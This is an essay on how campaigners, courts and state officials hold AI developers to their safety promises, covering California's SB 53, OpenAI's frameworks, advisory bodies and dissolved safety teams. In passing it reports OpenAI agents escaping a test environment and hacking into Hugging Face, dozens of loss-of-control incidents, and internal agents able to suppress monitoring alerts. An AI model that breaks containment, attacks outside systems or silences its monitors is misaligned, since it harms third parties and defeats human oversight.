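In California, the attorney general can now enforce an AI developer's published safety framework under SB 53. The law covers developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must not make misleading statements about their compliance. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the law's threshold for a catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

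A company that breaks these rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This is small for a company of OpenAI's size, but an investigation could do it more harm, because the state can demand internal records that no campaign group would see.

SB 53 lets developers decide most of what goes into their frameworks. A company can also revise its framework, as Anthropic did in 2026, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law basically requires a company to adopt a plan of its choice and be honest about it. This gives developers a reason to promise less.

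Before SB 53, activists could only publicise a company's failure to follow its published safety framework. Now the attorney general, and only the attorney general, can sue for a penalty. Activists can't bring the case or collect the money themselves, so their role is to find violations and persuade that office to act.

### OpenAI's "ambiguous" safeguards

The Midas Project made the first prominent claim under the new law in February 2026, days after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that, at this rating, the Preparedness Framework also required safeguards against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. OpenAI did not appear to have had those safeguards in place before the release.

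OpenAI said the group had misread the framework. It said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has high cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI conceded that the original wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

This defence depends on whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said its tests found no sign of it and that its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, agreed. But OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was relying on proxies. The Midas Project replied that an older, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

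Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, another AI policy group, read the same documents and said the wording didn't look ambiguous. Neither critic was neutral, since OpenAI had subpoenaed both groups in 2025 during its litigation with Musk. But their argument about timing doesn't depend on who was right about the wording. If OpenAI knew that its framework was unclear, it could have amended the framework before releasing the model instead of explaining it in a document published with the model.

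The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would not confirm or deny an investigation. That left OpenAI, which had written the rule, to judge whether the model met it and to interpret any doubtful wording. OpenAI also cited its "full testing and governance process" as evidence that it had complied. Employers in Edelman and colleagues' research defended themselves in much the same way.

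### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's next complaint was much easier to check. In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet its legal obligations. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, the company committed to giving each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories:

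- cyber offence
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Each tier has its own safeguards. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards included tiers or a section on any of the four categories.

The Midas Project said in September that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. OpenAI told Forlini it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explained how its practices fitted particular regulations.

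OpenAI had assessed these models under the older Preparedness Framework and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. But the Midas Project points out that this framework has no assessment for loss of control, so those results don't show that the company covered that risk under another heading. Loss of control was the danger the public had most reason to ask about after the Hugging Face incident.

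Having two frameworks makes it harder to hold OpenAI to either. The four categories match those in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, so OpenAI may have written the second document with several regulators in mind. A company can reasonably keep its working methods separate from its legal paperwork. But an outsider who quotes one document may be told that the company really works from the other, even though SB 53 is supposed to hold the company to the promises in its published framework.

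Unlike the Codex dispute, this one doesn't require judging how capable the model is, because anyone can check whether the system cards include the tiers. A court could still disagree with the Midas Project about what OpenAI had to publish. A company that assigned tiers internally and kept them private would satisfy a promise to assess each model, but nobody outside could confirm it.

### California's investigation and lawsuit

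Attorney General Rob Bonta did act against OpenAI that autumn, but over a different matter. OpenAI's agents had hacked into Hugging Face during a test in July. Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and his office served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) and later press reports. Bonta sued on November 16.

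SB 53 had been of limited use. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state had concluded that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold. Under SB 53, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in injured nobody. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that it had been a mistake to settle for it after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed his earlier, broader bill.

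A company could break a promise about supervising its tests without causing an incident it has to report, so the reporting threshold doesn't determine whether OpenAI followed its framework. But Bonta did not lead with the claim that OpenAI broke its framework. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, one against unfair competition and one against public nuisance. The introduction does not name SB 53 or either framework.

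OpenAI's promises still matter to the case. Bonta alleges that the company repeatedly gave the public misleading assurances that it monitored its models and tested them in secure, isolated environments. According to the complaint, OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

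The state is comparing promises with conduct, as the Midas Project does, but unfair competition law lets it do so for any public assurance, whether made in a safety framework, an interview or a blog post. SB 53 might still enter the case, since California's unfair competition law also prohibits business practices that break other laws. Based on its opening allegations, though, the lawsuit is mainly evidence that general consumer law can hold an AI developer to what it says, and only weak evidence that SB 53 can.

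The remedies also differ. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. That is far less than SB 53's maximum, although a court could find many violations. The state also wants restitution, any profits from the alleged violations, and court orders requiring OpenAI to stop the practices. Those orders would matter more than the fine to people who want safer testing.

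The investigation also produced information that activists could not have found in system cards. Xinhua reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but told investigators there had been more than 80. Bonta says the company refused to give details of the full set and answered the subpoenas mainly with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

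OpenAI's own research has also become evidence. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) notes that Bonta cites an October report in which the company disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. He also cites OpenAI's later finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. McDonnell and colleagues expected responsibility reports to help activists in this way.

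OpenAI replied that the lawsuit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. According to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI said its steps since July included publishing a technical report, commissioning an independent one, notifying the organisations affected, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for finding and disclosing further misalignment.

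OpenAI responded to criticism of how it kept its safety promises partly by creating another structure. If the new framework clearly states which incidents OpenAI will disclose, outsiders will be able to ask about the gap between 27 and 80 without a subpoena.

Other officials were pressuring OpenAI at the same time. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from the company after the break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The Midas Project can't take much credit for any of this, because its September complaint was about missing risk tiers and Bonta's lawsuit is about hacking and how OpenAI ran its tests.

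### A private citizen's lawsuit in Hawaii

In May 2025 Tamlyn Hunt, a public policy lawyer in Hawaii, sued to enforce OpenAI's promises without a state's backing. He asked a federal court to stop the company from offering its products in Hawaii until it had adequate safety measures. In his Scientific American opinion article, *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he said he was asking only for measures that OpenAI itself had called for.

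The commitments he relied on were looser than a safety framework. One was "Planning for AGI and Beyond", a 2023 OpenAI essay about preparing for AI that equals or exceeds humans. It sets out principles but contains few testable statements. Another was OpenAI's pledge to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research. The pledge includes a number, but outsiders can't see how a company divides up its computing resources.

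OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that public nuisance law does not cover "potential and abstract harm" from a lawful product, according to MLex's *OpenAI seeks to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025), and that Hunt was raising policy questions that a court could not resolve.

In September 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed the complaint in *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc.* without deciding whether a company has to keep such promises. To have standing to sue in federal court, a person must have suffered a concrete injury or face one imminently, the defendant's conduct must have caused it, and a ruling must be likely to remedy it.

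The judge found Hunt's claims about what AI could or might do to jobs, tourism and Hawaiian culture too speculative. Hunt also faced no more danger than anyone else in Hawaii, and his expertise in AI safety did not give him a personal stake. An order against OpenAI would not have removed the danger, because other companies could have kept offering similar systems there. The judge quoted an earlier ruling that had reminded people suing OpenAI that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting".

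These obstacles would stop most activists from suing over a safety framework. A framework is meant to prevent harm, so the best time to enforce it is before anyone has an injury to show. Bonta's position is stronger because a state can sue on behalf of the public, and because by November 2026 a company had actually been attacked. OpenAI will find it harder to object in San Francisco that the harm is abstract.

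The judge let Hunt amend all but one of the claims. *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that Hunt then filed an amended complaint, with a new request to block the use of AI in the state, and that the judge ordered OpenAI on October 9 to respond.

### Scorecards

Some groups compare many developers at once instead of accusing one of a particular breach. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, asks a panel of experts to grade the largest companies on their safety frameworks, risk assessments and other practices. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+ and Google DeepMind got a C. The other five companies (xAI, Meta and three Chinese developers) got a D or D−. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies' risk management in 2025 and gave Anthropic the highest score, 35%.

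Unlike a complaint about a broken promise, a scorecard can put pressure on a company that has promised nothing. It also gives customers and investors a simple way to compare companies. But graders mostly see what companies publish, so a developer with a long, well-written framework may outscore one with better safeguards and fewer documents. Diaz-Rainey and colleagues' climate study suggests that ratings of older kinds of corporate responsibility have the same weakness.

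### What the companies conceded

The table lists what each company did after the complaint, or after the events that led to it.

| Complaint | What the company did | Concession |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's overdue framework, 2025 | Published it about three months after its own deadline | A late document |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Published a model card three weeks after release, and later named some outside testers | A late document |
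| Hunt's lawsuit, 2025 | Asked the court to dismiss it | Nothing |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Defended its reading of the framework | Nothing, since it had clarified the wording before the complaint |
| GPT-5.6 and Astra, September 2026 | Said it had complied | Nothing in its reply |
| California's investigation and lawsuit, autumn 2026 | Strengthened its safeguards and created a disclosure framework before the state sued | A changed practice, but probably because of the break-in |

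An overdue document appeared after two of the six complaints, and one complaint coincided with a change in practice. None is known to have delayed a model or made a company withdraw one. The largest change followed an attack that had already alarmed the public, and OpenAI would have had strong reasons to make that change even without a published framework.

Both late documents date from before SB 53 took effect, and the law may have made this sort of concession harder. A company could publish an overdue report in 2025 and lose nothing by it, but one that does so in 2026 may be admitting that it broke the law, and its lawyers will probably prefer it to say that it was in compliance all along. Six cases can't establish that the law had this effect, especially as OpenAI was the target in all of the later ones.

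The count also leaves out whatever companies did to avoid a complaint. A developer that finishes its tests on time because it expects the Midas Project to check will not appear in a table like this. This deterrent effect could be the main benefit of a framework.

Researchers could look for that benefit by identifying each promise in old frameworks that outsiders can check, then recording how often each developer kept its promises before and after January 2026. Developers with revenue below $500 million would be a natural comparison group, because SB 53 does not require them to publish or follow a framework. Each group has only a handful of developers, so even a large difference might reflect the habits of one or two companies.

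## Advisory boards and safety committees at AI developers

A campaign group that catches a developer breaking its safety framework still needs the company's managers, or a prosecutor, to act. At some companies, it could also approach people outside management whose job is to question the managers' decisions, though how much that helps depends on their powers.

An outside advisory council gives opinions, which the company can ignore. A board committee may have the right to block a release. A trust or foundation that appoints directors leaves most decisions to them but can replace them. The table compares a current example of each, using OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, and what Anthropic has published about its trust.

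| | OpenAI's expert council on well-being | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | OpenAI | The board of OpenAI's nonprofit | The existing trustees, in consultation with Anthropic |
| What they may see | Whatever OpenAI shows them at meetings | The chair gets everything the company's board regularly gets, plus any other safety information that board receives | Probably depends on the trust agreement, which was not public in early October 2026 |
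| Whether they may speak publicly | No known rule | No known rule, though the chair has testified in court | No known rule |
| Whether they can stop anything | No | Yes, including the release of a model | Mainly by electing and removing directors |

### Advisers at Google, Axon and the Partnership on AI

On March 26, 2019, Google announced an external council of eight experts to advise it on AI ethics. The council was supposed to meet four times a year and write reports on the company's projects, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. Its members included Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. On April 1, a group of employees published an open letter asking Google to remove James, whose views they called "anti-trans, anti-LGBTQ, and anti-immigrant" (Fortune, 2019).

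Another council member, Alessandro Acquisti, had withdrawn two days earlier. Thousands of employees signed the letter, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to employee criticism*. Google dissolved the council on April 4. In a note added to the original announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019), Google promised to find "different ways of getting outside opinions".

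The employees had asked Google to remove one council member, and it removed all eight. This met their demand but changed nothing about Google's products. The episode is also an unusually clear case of a new responsibility structure attracting a campaign, since the employees would not have written their letter without the council. The councils in Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework are internal.

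Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an AI ethics board that lasted longer and achieved more. Its members had influenced some of the company's decisions, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). In 2019, for example, Axon took the board's advice not to put facial recognition on its body cameras.

In May 2022 Axon's ethics board voted to caution the company against developing drones armed with Tasers, according to Input's *Axon's ethics board resigns over CEO's dystopic Taser drone plan*. Soon afterwards, following mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, chief executive Rick Smith announced the drones as a way to stop school shootings. MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022) reports that board members had "pleaded with the company to pull back" before the announcement, and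 that Smith was still defending the plan a few days after it.

Nine members, most of the board, announced their resignations on June 6. Axon paused the project and said it had only meant to start a conversation, according to a statement quoted in Police Magazine's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022). One board member, Barry Friedman, objected that Smith had started it by "jumping over the head of the board" (Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*). But Axon later bought a company that makes drones for the military, according to Reilly in *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*.

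The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, academics and campaign groups, advises a whole industry. Access Now, a digital rights group, resigned from it in October 2020. Access Now said in its letter that it had learned from other members, but that it saw "an increasingly smaller role for civil society" and that the partnership had not changed how its member companies behaved.

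The partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that it was working closely with companies to adjust their behaviour, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI*. The partnership had taken some public positions, including opposing the use of algorithms to decide who stays in jail before trial. But it rarely revealed which members had contributed to a paper, so outsiders could not easily use its papers to hold a particular company to account. After Access Now left, the partnership continued to operate, and in 2023 it published voluntary guidance on releasing large AI models safely. The resignation is not known to have won any concession.

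### OpenAI's well-being council and "adult mode"

OpenAI created an expert council in October 2025 to advise on how ChatGPT affects users' emotions and mental health. Most members were researchers in psychology, psychiatry or the effects of technology on young people. OpenAI had already consulted some of them informally about parental controls, and it credits them with the caring tone of the messages parents receive when a teenager may be in distress. OpenAI kept the final say, stating that "we remain responsible for the decisions we make".

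That same month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. The council's eight members unanimously warned against it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. They expected some users to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and children to find ways to access the feature. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said OpenAI risked building a "sexy suicide coach". OpenAI kept working on the feature despite the council's warning.

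In March 2026 OpenAI shelved its plan for an erotic ChatGPT indefinitely, saying it would first do long-term research on the effects. The council had wanted the plan stopped, but so had several others. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) suggests that investors may have been decisive, because some of them saw little profit in the plan and a large risk to the company's reputation. Engineers were also struggling to stop the models from describing illegal acts, and the system for estimating users' ages was wrong about one time in ten.

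The council probably helped, since its warning gave other opponents of the feature an expert opinion to cite. But OpenAI had gone ahead after hearing that warning in private, and dropped the plan only after investors objected and technical problems mounted. Campaigners could use the warning only after it reached the press. By June 2026, OpenAI's page about the council listed six members, down from eight, with no explanation.

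### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

The Safety and Security Committee has much more power, and OpenAI has promised California and Delaware that the committee will keep it. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that may weigh a public mission against profit. The OpenAI nonprofit controls the new company. The two states' attorneys general agreed not to oppose the change in exchange for commitments about OpenAI's governance.

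Under the California agreement, the committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, and a contract gives it an effective right of approval over the company's actions on safety and security. It can demand safeguards or halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. On safety and security, directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

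Kolter testified in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had held up others by asking for more data, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026), an audit of OpenAI's commitments by advocates from Encode and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, quotes the testimony. Kolter's account is the best evidence that any of these bodies has restrained a developer, although he did not publicly say when the delays happened or what the committee was worried about. Outsiders learned of the delays only because Musk had sued.

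CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, that September. Managers can also withhold a model themselves, so this case is weak evidence of the safety committee's influence.

OpenAI's safety committee can stop only the activity it knows about. The company's agents broke into Hugging Face during testing, before any release. On June 27, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI has since said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

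Kolter was also the only director of the nonprofit who did not sit on the company's board. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) also records that the agreements required at least one more such director within a year. In September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named one, and the two directors it had added in July served on both boards. Both new directors run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

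No outsider is known to have won a demand by taking it to OpenAI's safety committee, but the attorneys general did secure the committee's powers. They used their leverage over OpenAI to turn an internal arrangement into a commitment that the company can't quietly withdraw. The nonprofit must notify California before any material change to the committee's authority, senior managers meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and a San Francisco court settles disputes over the agreement.

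This lets campaigners question OpenAI indirectly, by asking the attorney general to put their questions to the company. OpenAI must also publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to disclose in the first one how the committee has used its powers and what it knew before the Hugging Face attack. The group has also urged the attorneys general to monitor what OpenAI discloses.

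### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees meant to balance the public's interests with those of the company's stockholders. In 2023 the trust could elect one of the company's five directors and was due to elect a majority later, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. In October 2026 they were the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Neil Shah, who runs a global health charity. One seat was vacant.

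Anthropic described the current arrangement when it filed to go public that month. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the trust holds a single special share that elects a majority of the board and has no expiry date. Through a jointly owned company, the seven founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. Activists can buy ordinary shares, but Anthropic warns in the filing that holders of ordinary shares "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. A shareholder proposal could therefore embarrass Anthropic's managers but could pass only if the founders allowed it.

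The trust also lacked a majority of the serving directors, because one of the four seats it fills on the seven-seat board was empty. It had chosen three of the six directors then serving. According to the blogger loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the chief executive could break a tie under the rules in force before the listing. If the trust's directors had split from the others, the chief executive's side would have won.

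The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's choice for one of its four seats, or its removal of that director without cause, and let Anthropic's employees decide by vote. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports this in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), citing TechCrunch. The rule limits the trust, but it could also give activist employees a formal vote on who governs their employer, which none of the employees at Google, Microsoft or OpenAI had.

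An earlier critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust under terms Anthropic had not published. The trust agreement was still not public in early October 2026, according to loops. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, also calls the trust opaque but reports that it can stop company decisions.

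The trust is not known to have stopped one, or to have granted anything activists asked for. Campaigners know the trustees' names and can write to them, but can't vote them out if they don't answer, because the trustees choose their own successors. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, expects the listing to put the arrangement under more pressure. A first real test might be a dispute in which safety would cost the new shareholders a lot of money.

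### Whether advisers have most influence when they resign

Campaigners sometimes assume that advisers can achieve more by resigning than by staying. In July 2020, before Facebook's Oversight Board had begun reviewing the company's decisions about what users may post, a group of organisations wrote to five of its members. The letter, published in Accountable Tech's *Advocacy groups release open letter* (2020), urged them to demand real authority at once or publicly step down. None of the five is known to have resigned over it.

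Axon is the strongest example of an advisory board making a company more receptive to activist demands. The board had voted against the company's drone plan and appealed privately, but Axon paused the plan only when most of the board resigned. The press was also ridiculing the plan, however, so Axon might have paused it anyway.

The other resignations achieved less. Acquisti left Google's council before employees published their letter, but Google dissolved the council only after thousands of employees had signed. Access Now's departure had no known effect. OpenAI's committee delayed two models without any known resignation, and Axon's board had also won on facial recognition before its members resigned. One success in three resignations is far too little evidence for a general rule. The count also leaves out advisers who left unnoticed and companies that gave way to a private threat of resignation.

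Resignation plausibly works best for advisers with no formal power. The company chose them partly for their reputations, so their departure is embarrassing, and they give up little by going. Being ready to leave also protects them from co-optation, since they have less reason to soften their criticism. But they can resign only once, and the members who objected least remain. A member of OpenAI's committee would lose much more by resigning, including a say over the next release, and the nonprofit's board would choose the replacement.

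## What happens to outside leverage when safety teams are dissolved

How a company treats outside campaigners after it closes a safety team is some evidence of what the team had done for them. If safety teams make companies more receptive, campaigners should do worse after a closure, because they have lost someone to write to, a source of information and an ally who could argue their case inside the company. If safety teams mainly absorb criticism, groups that held back because the team seemed to be dealing with the problem should start criticizing the company, and might win more than before.

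On either view, closing a safety team gives critics a new grievance and frees some well-informed people to speak, so a burst of bad press in the first few weeks doesn't show which view is right. Later concessions are better evidence. But a company may close a team because its managers have already lost interest in the work, in which case they might have conceded less even if they had kept the team.

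### The closures from 2023 to 2026

The best-known cases come from Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI.

| Date | Team | What happened to its people or work |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Microsoft's ethics and society team | Most staff had moved elsewhere in the company five months earlier, and Microsoft eliminated the remaining team |
| November 2023 | Meta's Responsible AI team | Most joined the generative AI group and some joined AI infrastructure |
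| May 2024 | OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people | OpenAI folded it into its broader research |
| October 2024 | OpenAI's AGI readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for such AI | Other teams took on some of the research |
| Early 2026 | OpenAI's mission alignment team, which promoted the company's stated mission | Its seven staff moved to other teams |
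| July 2026 | OpenAI's safety teams in general | They still exist, but report to an executive in charge of both research and safety |
| July 2026 (disputed) | OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks | Senior staff lead on separate subjects, and OpenAI says the team still exists |

The companies gave similar reasons for most of these changes. Meta told Reuters (2023) that it wanted the staff closer to the development of its core products. According to Calcalist, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the 2026 changes were meant to integrate research, safety, security and model development more deeply. Data Phoenix reports that OpenAI called the mission alignment team a support function and its closure a routine reorganisation.

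Integration can be a good reason to dissolve a safety team, since safety staff who work alongside the designers can object early. Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* quotes a former employee who said that product staff would read the company's AI principles and say "I don't know how this applies". The work can also continue after a team closes. During Musk's lawsuit, Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, said that about 200 people worked on safety there and that other teams were doing some of the closed teams' research, according to *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI*.

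Managers may also have other reasons for dissolving a safety team. In October 2022 John Montgomery, a Microsoft vice president, told the ethics and society team that most of its members would move. In a recording that Platformer obtained, he said the pressure from the chief executive and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's newest models to customers was "very very high". He also said the team was "evolving" and would not go away, but Microsoft eliminated it on March 6, 2023.

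Moving safety staff into product groups could make products safer and still leave outsiders with less leverage. A safety engineer in a product group reports to a manager who has a launch date to meet, and campaigners may never learn that the engineer exists. Kalev and colleagues' research on diversity programmes suggests a further risk, since a goal tends to be neglected when no specific person is responsible for it.

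### Little followed at Microsoft and Meta

Microsoft's team had about 30 members in 2020 and seven after the October reorganisation. In 2022 it wrote a memo about Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text. The team warned that users could imitate an artist's style just by typing the artist's name, which could threaten artists' livelihoods and damage Microsoft's brand. It suggested blocking living artists' names and creating a marketplace for their work. Employees told Platformer that Microsoft did neither before launching the tool in test countries. Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

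Artists were making much the same complaint in public. Their allies inside Microsoft apparently won them little, and the public read about the memo only after Microsoft had closed the team. On this issue at least, the closure can't have hurt the artists much.

The press treated Microsoft's closure of its AI ethics team as a bad sign, as in *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal* (Meyer, 2023). The closure isn't known to have led to an open letter from former members or a legislative inquiry. Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes the company's rules, and said it was investing more in the work overall. Its decision in 2025 to cut off some services to an Israeli intelligence unit shows that it could still make a substantial concession without the team. But that dispute was about a customer's conduct rather than the design of a product, so it is weak evidence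 of what the team would have achieved.

Meta's closure drew even less response. Meta had already disbanded another group, Responsible Innovation, while cutting costs in September 2022, according to Fortune (2022). In August 2025, journalists obtained internal Meta rules that allowed its chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. The company's chief ethicist was among the staff who had approved the rules. Meta removed those passages after the journalists asked about them, so outsiders could still win a quick change from the company by using a leaked document.

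### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team closed ten months later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites people familiar with the team who said it never received the promised computing power. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for the specialised chips used to train AI. In 2026, Tech Brew relayed a New Yorker report that the team had received only 1–2% of the company's computing power, on the company's oldest hardware.

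That would be between a twentieth and a tenth of the promised amount if both percentages have the same base. The bases may differ, because OpenAI promised a share of what it had in July 2023 and went on to acquire much more. The company also had three years left to keep the promise. But if it planned to catch up later, it had little reason to keep refusing the team's requests.

The team's members knew about the shortfall, but the public learned of it only after the team was dissolved. The promise may have protected OpenAI, because the company could answer anyone worried about long-term risks by pointing to a team that had been promised a fifth of its computing power. This is some of the best evidence from an AI developer that a safety team can deflect criticism of the company.

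The promise became useful to outsiders once they knew OpenAI might have broken it. In July 2024 five senators wrote to the company, and their first question was whether it planned to honour the promise (Office of Senator Schatz, 2024). *U.S. Senators demand details on OpenAI's safety practices and working conditions* (The Decoder, 2024) reports that the letter followed press reports based partly on former employees' accounts.

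OpenAI replied about two weeks before the senators' deadline. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reports that the company said it would continue to allocate 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over multiple years. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote the next day that the 20% covered safety efforts across the whole company.

The senators got a quick answer and a renewed promise, but the new promise is easier to keep. The 2023 promise reserved computing power for one research problem, while the new one covers safety efforts across the company, which could include work on ChatGPT's content filters. The new promise is also harder to check, because few people other than senior managers can see how much computing power the whole company uses for safety, whereas the head of the Superalignment team could tell whether the team had received its share.

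### Former staff as critics

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned in May 2024, and news of the team's closure followed within days (Goldman (2024)). Leike wrote that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. Their departure may therefore have caused the closure rather than resulted from it.

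OpenAI soon made two concessions. After journalists revealed that it had required departing employees to agree never to criticise it or risk losing their shares, OpenAI apologised within a week and released most former staff from those terms. On May 28, eleven days after news of the closure, its board created the Safety and Security Committee, which later gained the power to stop a release. OpenAI might have created the committee anyway, since it said at the time that it had begun training its next major model. But the resignations gave the company an obvious reason to show that someone was still in charge of safety.

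In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff warn the public about risks. Republican Senator Grassley cited the letter when he questioned OpenAI about its employee agreements (Grassley 2024), and in 2025 he introduced a bill to protect AI whistleblowers. William Saunders, a former member of the Superalignment team, signed the letter and testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. He and Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, publicly supported the California safety bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed.

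Some of these informed critics had left OpenAI before the team closed, Saunders in February 2024 and Kokotajlo in April. The closure still gave their warnings more force, because they could point to it as proof. More people left that summer. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone.

OpenAI's AGI readiness team closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned to work on AI policy more independently. He later founded AVERI, a non-profit that argues for outside audits of AI developers. An outsider with his experience may do more for activists than an ally inside the company, though he lost access to its unpublished plans.

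In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked to file a brief in Musk's lawsuit, arguing that the nonprofit should keep control of the company. They included Jeffrey Wu, one of the safety researchers who had left in 2024, and Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI readiness. In May OpenAI said the nonprofit would stay in control, and attributed the decision to talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general could have blocked the restructuring, so they probably influenced the decision more than the brief did.

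Former staff also helped campaigners who had never worked at OpenAI. Two watchdog groups used insiders' accounts, court documents and press reports to compile "The OpenAI Files", a collection of evidence about the company's leadership and safety culture (Fortune, 2025). But staff also leave and speak out at companies that have not closed a safety team. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic publicly resigned in a single week that February.

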